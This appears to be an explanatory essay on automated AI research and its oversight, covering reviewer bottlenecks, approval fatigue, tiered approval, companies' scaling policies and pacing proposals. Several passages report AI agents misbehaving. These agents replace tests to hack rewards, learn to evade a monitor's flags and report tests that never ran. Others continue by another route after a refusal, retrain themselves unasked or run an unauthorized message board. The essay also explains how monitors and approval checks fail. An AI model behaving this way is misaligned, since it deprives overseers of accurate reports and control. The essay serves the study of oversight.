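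Catching a third of these bugs is a useful gain, because the company's engineers had missed all of them. But the other two-thirds would still have got through, and the bugs were accidental. A reviewer that sees only a code change may not notice that an agent left bad results out of its report or chose the luckiest of several runs. Claude also writes most of the code, so the writer and the reviewer may miss the same bugs. The analysis looked at changes that had caused incidents, so it doesn't show how many good changes the reviewer would have delayed.

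### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Laboratories increasingly run agents in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that having the agents monitor one another often doesn't work. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would have cost at least

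(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less with two other models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from a test of a single agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

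Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders finished their own parts of the program, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients or fix it. Across all five models, single agents led teams by 24 points, but the gap shrank to four points after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This is a correlation, and the model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

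Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. This combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. With the news recommender, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, which was still eight points behind.

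A research team could fail in the same way if one agent prepares the data, another trains the model and a third scores it. Each might do its own part correctly while test data leaks into training, because no agent is responsible for checking the whole experiment. A monitor's flags also achieve little unless somebody is responsible for acting on them. For example, OpenAI's staff saw its agents' unauthorized message board weeks before the company shut it down.

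The experiment doesn't show how much a safety lead would slow research. The safer sepsis programs inevitably cost more per patient because the researchers had chosen conflicting goals. A team with eight coders would lose at most an eighth of its coding effort if the lead only checked work, and it might save some of that time by catching errors early.

### Dependence on visible reasoning

An agent's commands often leave its purpose unclear. An agent that copies a test file into another folder may be making a backup or preparing to train on the answers. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this can show which it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from most of the major laboratories, recommends checking this reasoning for signs of intended misconduct, but warns that the method is imperfect and may not remain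 available.

Monitors are at risk of relying on reasoning that looks innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Lermen points out that models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and that researchers are developing models that reason partly in internal numbers instead of words.

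Research agents could make this problem worse without trying to hide anything. An agent looking for efficiency might find that its successor works faster without writing out each thought. A loop that scores only speed and accuracy would keep that change, and people would lose one of their best sources of evidence about the successor. The laboratory could make readable reasoning a condition of acceptance, but it would give up whatever speed or ability the rejected designs offered. How large that loss would be is an open question.

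AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor frontier models are already weakening.

### Training against the monitor's flags

A laboratory that catches an agent cheating will want to train it not to. The simplest method is to lower the agent's reward whenever a monitor flags cheating. The agent can then avoid the penalty by behaving honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish between them.

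Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested ways to reduce reward hacking in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model was trained on programming problems where it could also get a high reward by replacing the tests. The researchers ran each version of the training ten times. With simple penalties, most runs still ended in hacking, and the penalties greatly reduced the model's capability. With another AI model as the monitor, the trained model was only slightly better at honest programming than before training, and far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

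Real monitors make mistakes in a pattern that a model can learn to exploit, and this was a bigger problem than low accuracy. The researchers also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random, leaving no pattern to exploit. These worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With the 90% version, a hack earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

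Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also made the model evade the monitor more often. Including easier problems reduced hacking, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Wong and colleagues used these lessons to improve training for two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing short biographies, and some versions brought hacking back down to its level before training. Penalties can improve a model's behavior, but fewer flags alone don't show that they have. The experiments used a small model that didn't write out its reasoning, so the results may not apply to frontier agents.

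A research loop can create the same problem without any training if its acceptance gate rejects every change that a monitor flags. In a loop where 3% of experiments are real improvements and 1% are fake ones, a monitor that catches three-quarters of the fakes and raises no false alarms cuts the fake share of accepted changes from a quarter to about 8%. But the monitor can't recognize any of the fakes that remain, and the agent builds its later work on them.

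One precaution is to keep a second monitor that has no influence on training or acceptance, much like a held-out test. If the first monitor starts flagging less work and the second doesn't, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags instead of behaving better. Adding the second monitor roughly doubles the cost of reading the records. The precaution works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, which is less likely if both are versions of the same model.

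## Human approval and human direction

A person is less likely than a second AI monitor to share the first monitor's blind spots, and can also judge whether the research was worth doing. How much a person catches depends on when they step in. The table compares four roles for a person in a run the size of Karpathy's, with 700 experiments in 48 hours and 20 real improvements. It assumes a person needs five minutes to approve an experiment before it starts and half an hour to study a finished one.

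| Role | What a person can catch | What gets past | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the scorer | A goal that is pointless or easy to game | Anything the agent does later | Hours or days before the run, none during it |
| Approving single actions | A harmful step before it happens | Harm spread over many innocent-looking steps | 58 hours, with the agent waiting |
| Approving finished changes | Leaked test data, brittle tricks | Harm done during the experiment | 10 hours for the 20 improvements |
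| Auditing afterwards | Faults that recur, staff who don't understand the work | Anything outside the sample | 11 hours for a sample of 22, with no waiting |

Getting human approval even once per experiment would take longer than running the experiment, and an agent that asked before every command would need approval many times.

### How approval limits the speedup

Waiting for people matters more as agents get faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a share p of the original time becomes k times faster, then

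overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose a research cycle used to take 100 hours, and 10 of those hours still need a person. Agents do the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.8 hours. The cycle now takes 11.8 hours, about 8.5 times faster than before. If requiring approval means a person must do 20 of the original 100 hours, agents do the other 80 in 1.6 hours. The cycle then takes 21.6 hours, about 4.6 times faster than the original.

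Even infinitely fast agents would raise the speedup only to five. Cutting the human share from 20 hours to 15 would raise it to six, so a laboratory in a hurry has a strong incentive to reduce review.

The formula assumes that the agent stops while it waits. An agent that works on something else in the meantime loses less time, but it then finishes changes faster than people can read them.

### Review is already the bottleneck

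Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. They also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The most detailed data come from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

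The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but the median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

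Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the missing reviews would not have caught much. He and colleagues caution that reversals don't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. Reversals are an even weaker signal in a research loop, since a change that leaks test data into training raises the score and nobody has a reason to reverse it.

Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied projects from 224 organizations. By June 2026, changes with traceable AI use received 36% as many reviewer comments per line as all changes had in early 2024. Other changes received 46% as many, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline.

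AI assistance has not solved the problem of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that most surveyed developers used AI to understand the changes they reviewed, but its results show no sign that this reduced the extra work. Interviews suggest that people often turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

Lermen estimates that the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read, assuming that each agent produces 1,000 tokens a second. Together the agents would write nearly a trillion tokens a day, while the researchers could read about 100 million words. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, the gap widens to about a millionfold by 2030.

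No laboratory has described anything on that scale, but far fewer agents can also write more than people can read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time. Agents writing throughout those hours at a tenth of Lermen's speed would produce nearly nine million tokens, and a person who read all day would get through less than 2% of them.

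### Approving without reading

People seem least reliable when they approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

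An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. A smaller study found people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately still allowed about 40% of those seven.

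Some approval requests don't give a person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use the classifier instead of approving each action ship about 25% more pull requests. If approval requests caused the whole difference, they would reduce the number of pull requests a developer ships by about a fifth. The true effect may be much smaller, because the most active developers may also be the most eager to turn the requests off.

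### What people add by directing the work

People can help a research loop more by telling the agent what to work on than by approving its commands. Li and colleagues measured this with AutoBenchmark, a system they built in which an agent writes tests that are hard for AI models. A lower score means a harder test. The agent ran on Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, and revised each test over ten rounds.

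In one condition the agent got no direction and chose its own subject. In another, a researcher told it in one sentence what to test. In a third, a researcher wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The table shows how four models scored on the best version from each condition. The directed versions tested whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism.

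| Human direction | Muse Spark (main solver) | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The one-sentence instruction hardly helped except against Opus 5, but detailed direction roughly halved the main solver's score. The agent never saw results for Nemotron or Opus 5, so it had not simply found weaknesses in the two models it did work with.

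Direction also helped partway through a run. The agent was stuck after five rounds of work on a test about repairing faults that quietly make AI training worse, and the main solver still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run in two and told one copy of the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade how the repaired code behaved. The guided copy lowered the solver's score to 64.2, while the unguided copy lowered it only to 88.1.

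The experiment is small, with ten tasks per test and only one run without direction. That run may have scored badly partly because the agent picked an easy subject. The detailed specification also came with selected sources, so the results don't show whether the detail or the sources mattered more. On another test of avoiding research ideas that have already failed, Opus 5's score fell only from 90.7 with a single sentence of direction to 84.4 with detailed direction. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

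Still, the results fit what OpenAI sees in its own research. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

Under Amdahl's law, direction of this kind also does little to limit the loop's speedup. Writing a specification takes skilled time, but the researcher does it before the loop starts, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it again.

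### Will human judgment keep its value?

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want laboratories to build AI that does research with people instead of AI that improves itself alone. They argue that this approach, which they call co-improvement, is both faster and safer. People and AI are good at different things, so together they should find major new ideas sooner, and people who take part in every cycle can notice when the goal is wrong. They also expect models to get much better at collaboration once developers train and test them for it, as happened with coding.

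The claim about speed is the weaker of the two. It is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it depends on AI being too immature to do the research by itself. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once it does, human involvement will slow research down, and laboratories will have to value it for safety alone. AutoBenchmark supports the view that people still help, but it isn't an independent test because Weston co-wrote it.

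The claim about safety could hold for longer if people understand what they are directing. Working with AI may erode that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code afterward, and on average saved no significant time.

One argument against relying on human judgment is that AI advances mostly through work that agents already do well. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Choosing good problems may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

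Its main evidence is the comparison of next steps, in which the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time at moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two figures give a rough idea of when a model should take over. If researchers go wrong at a share w of such moments, a model that always chose the next step would win

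64% × w + 20% × (1 − w)

of the comparisons. That exceeds 50% only if w is above about 68%. Researchers would have to be wrong more than two-thirds of the time before handing over every decision paid off. The estimate is crude, because Anthropic selected both sets of moments and the 20% figure covers several models. It does suggest that in early 2026 a model was more useful as an adviser to a researcher who was stuck than as a replacement for one who wasn't.

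That may not last. The best model's rate on the first set rose by 13 points in the five months to April. But AutoBenchmark's agent still needed detailed help in October, long after models had become better than people at speeding up training code. Agents seem to be learning to choose good problems more slowly than they learned to optimize a fixed score, but it would be rash to base a permanent safeguard on their never learning to choose well.

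### What meaningful approval needs

A person may need to approve a change even when the agent's research judgment is better than theirs, because the person is responsible for what the change does. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, which is a problem for any law that requires only human approval.

The reviewer has to see the work at the right level of detail. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of the rejected plans are surely matters of taste, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Copying a dataset, for example, is harmless unless the dataset contains the test answers, and the command alone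 may not show whether it does.

People have to rely on summaries if agents write thousands of times more than anyone can read, but an agent's own summary may report tests that never ran, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did. The scores, logs and list of changed files that a person uses to decide on approval should therefore come from software that the agent can't edit. That software should also check that the version it runs is the one the person approved.

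Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who has four hours a day and spends half an hour on each change can study eight changes a day. If agents produce 50, the laboratory has to discard some, leave some waiting, or review some superficially. A daily limit on changes would protect the quality of review but slow research.

Finally, an agent must not be able to work around a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but it continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. Reviewers also need protection from their managers, because a right to refuse is of little use if exercising it damages their careers.

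Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to check whether people understand the work they have approved. An auditor picks a piece of research and calls in the people responsible for it at short notice. They have to explain the design, the process and the results in a meeting of about 90 minutes, without using AI. If nobody can explain an important part, work on it stops, along with any release that depends on it, until somebody can. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers don't know.

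By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of each task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. Under present practice, that person can approve the output without understanding how it works.

The audits rely on sampling. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

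1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 1%, the same chance requires about 230 audits. Audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they will probably miss a single dangerous change.

A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's time, not counting setup. That is little time for a large laboratory, and research continues during the audits. Failed audits that halt work would set the laboratory back more, and only a real trial could show how often they would happen.

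### Saving people for the steps that matter

Most steps in a research loop don't need a person's attention. A tiered scheme lets the agent take small, reversible steps alone and requires a person's approval for rare, large or irreversible ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several coding tools that automatically approve everything inside the sandbox and interrupt only when an action would cross its boundary. A laboratory could likewise approve five-minute experiments automatically and require a person's approval for large training runs, changes to safety data and deployment. The Infinity Machine's rule of holding suspiciously large gains for human review is another example.

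This can save a lot of time. If 1% of the 700 experiments in a run like Karpathy's needed half an hour of review each, a person would spend three and a half hours reviewing instead of 58.

The weakness is that someone or something has to decide which steps need approval. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted software tools by their possible consequences, such as spending money or deleting data. On 100 unfamiliar tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, its action labels exactly matched people's labels 69% of the time, and it got the main kind of action right 90% of the time. It saw only a general description of each tool, so it couldn't distinguish deleting a scratch file from deleting a dataset. Labeling a dangerous step as harmless lets it run without human approval, which is worse than the few minutes wasted when a harmless step is labeled dangerous.

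Size limits have a similar gap, because an agent can divide a large training run into ten small ones, each under the limit. It may do this for ordinary engineering reasons rather than to avoid review. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined size of related steps, which requires a way to identify them.

People don't necessarily take more care when they get fewer requests. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for whether the agent could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first, or could never take it. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but these participants let through about 60% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% for those who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they usually said yes when asked.

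When a classifier flags a step, it is safer to block the step by default and require a person to give a reason for allowing it than to simply pass it to a person for approval. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If it had instead passed those commands to the testers, and they had refused 17% of them, as they did early in their sessions, the combined system would have stopped only about 15% of the dangerous commands. People would presumably look harder at a rare request with a warning attached, but how much harder is unknown.

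Anthropic still advises people to personally review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems. A laboratory that follows this advice in its research loops should also prevent the agent from changing the rules for what counts as high-stakes, because the agent could avoid the delay of a review by relabeling a large step as a small one.

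## Rules set by companies and governments

A company can also avoid its own reviews by redefining which steps count as dangerous, so scientists have tried to agree on limits that no company can change by itself. In March 2024, researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One red line rules out AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers AI that creates new systems at least as capable as itself.

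It is hard to decide how much approval and assistance is enough. When OpenAI's Sol post-trained a smaller model, a researcher had approved the work but gave Sol only a loosely worded prompt. That probably didn't cross the line, because the new model was weaker than Sol. The agent in Irregular's experiment retrained its own model when nobody had mentioned training. On a plain reading, that did cross the line, even though the skill the agent gained was trivial.

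### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the red line into practical steps in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended four safeguards. The examples in the table come from Anthropic, which describes its plans in unusual detail.

| Safeguard | What Anthropic has done | What is missing |
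|---|---|---|
| Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models | Set a goal of logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems | Evidence that people understand the work they approve |
| Tools detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Extended monitoring to most internal use of agents | Evidence that the tools work on agents that try to evade them |
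| The company quickly tells its government about catastrophic risks | Promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | A faster, direct warning to the government |
| Security stops outsiders, staff and AI systems from stealing critical software | Started research projects on much stronger security | Protection against the best-resourced attackers |

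No laboratory appears to have fully adopted any of the four. Clymer and colleagues wanted the first two in place before agents automate most internal research. They define that point as when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

Estimates differ on whether Anthropic has reached this threshold. In March, its researchers estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. If so, giving it up would cut output by 75%, compared with roughly 50% for the layoffs. But *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speedup of only 1.6 times in engineering, which implies a loss of 37.5%.

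The other two safeguards apply later, once agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing used for frontier training. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a way to measure this. They warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waits for clear proof will probably be too late.

### What the companies have promised

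Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

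A doubled rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of methods would each normally triple in a year. Together they would multiply a model's effective scale by nine. At double the rate, the year's increase would be

9 × 9 = 81

times, not 18.

In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could contribute a great deal to progress without crossing the threshold. If AI only made up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, the overall rate would stay the same and the threshold would not apply. That makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that people could lose most of their role in research without triggering the rule, as long as their replacements were expensive and progress stayed steady.

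Crossing the threshold requires an outside review of Anthropic's risk report if the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic also plans to test its models for dangerous tendencies and improve its security. It recommends a stronger standard for the whole industry, including limits that even a company's chief executive could not get around, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard alone.

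Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but the company would decide whether to do so.

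Anthropic has so far found that its models fall short of the threshold, but in February it said that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers.

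METR estimated in October that the pace had roughly doubled, which suggests that the company may be close to meeting the second condition, or may already have met it. But the estimate's range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, is too wide to be sure.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can do research better than human scientists, or if the company keeps producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. High requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards, a firmer promise than Anthropic's.

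None of the GPT-5.6 models reached even the High level, although OpenAI's research organization was soon using about three agent workdays for every human workday. An agent that works all day may still be much less useful than a good engineer, so an assessment of agents depends heavily on whether it measures their working time or their usefulness.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. At each level, the framework mainly recommends stronger protection for the model's weights. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level, but the company has since released much stronger models.

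In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Jackson asks which configurations of AI development need stronger safeguards and how to distinguish them from routine work, rather than starting with the speed of progress. A rule of this kind could depend, for example, on whether an agent can change its successor's training data without review. A company can check that before starting a run, but it can measure a doubling of progress only afterwards. But such a rule might restrict a weak agent as much as a strong one.

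### Why a trigger is hard to choose

Computing power is an attractive trigger for rules because governments can count chips and inspect data centers. But it tracks capability poorly when better methods drive progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier.

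If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed limit would soon miss that model, while a limit that fell each year would eventually cover much ordinary research. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. This would be a problem for international agreements, which often assume that inspectors only need to watch the largest clusters.

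The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of the pace of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is just one input. A rule that takes effect when AI writes 80% of a company's code would already have applied to Anthropic, regardless of any change in its pace of research.

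Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even a test that still works may not show whether progress has doubled. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. It gains fewer points each time, so progress seems to be slowing, but its error rate halves each time, which looks like steady progress.

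Applying a trigger based on automation also requires determining what caused an acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. People could have developed those models without help from AI.

### A limit on pretraining loss

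In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text it has not seen and is much like the score in autoresearch. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Loss is a useful measure because it reflects better methods as well as greater computing power. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

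But loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which models often learn to cheat.

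Companies could also game the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 0.5% of the units of text in the test contain that letter, and a company makes its model treat them as a million times less likely than they are. Using natural logarithms, the average loss rises by

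0.005 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.069

At the recent rate, this would hide about five months of progress. An inspector could catch such a crude trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still consider a loss limit better than nothing and would combine it with other measures.

### Proposals to slow the loop

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or specify what pacing would involve.

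The Institute for Progress, a policy organization, counted over 1,300 signatures on the letter and examined its argument. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, but less evidence about how much automation would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It proposes conditional pacing, in which the government would set thresholds for the riskiest research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources toward safety research or toward wider use of existing AI.

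IFP also makes 23 recommendations that it considers worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Companies would disclose more about how they automate research. Congress would protect whistleblowers and give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for testing AI. Other recommendations cover defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, export controls on chips, and talks with China. Several would fund technology to verify what a data center is doing, including one fully verifiable data center. These measures would do little to slow research now, but they are meant to make a slowdown possible later.

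*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators who work inside the laboratory with access similar to an employee's. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

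Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of this plan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported its commitment to embedded evaluators in September, and the evaluators have since started work. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

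A waiting period costs less research than its length suggests, because the company can keep using the old model in the meantime. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

w × (1 − 1/k)

days. When k is 1.5, a 14-day wait costs about five days and a 90-day wait costs 30. When k is 4, the delays are about 10 and 68 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model brings a large jump, which is when people most need time to examine it. The formula assumes that the company doesn't use the new model on the sly and that nothing else holds up the research.

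Another approach is to limit how much computing goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping this at 15% of a company's computing, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses. In their example, a company that currently uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research would cut that to 15%, leaving the research with less than a quarter of its current computing. If research output rises with the square root of computing, as in Cotra's simple model, output would fall by about half. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of extremely rapid self-improvement) by a year.

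A cap on capabilities research would require a definition of that research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies would have a strong reason to relabel their projects. The broader definition would make the cap harder to evade, but it would also cover an unknown amount of useful research that poses little danger.

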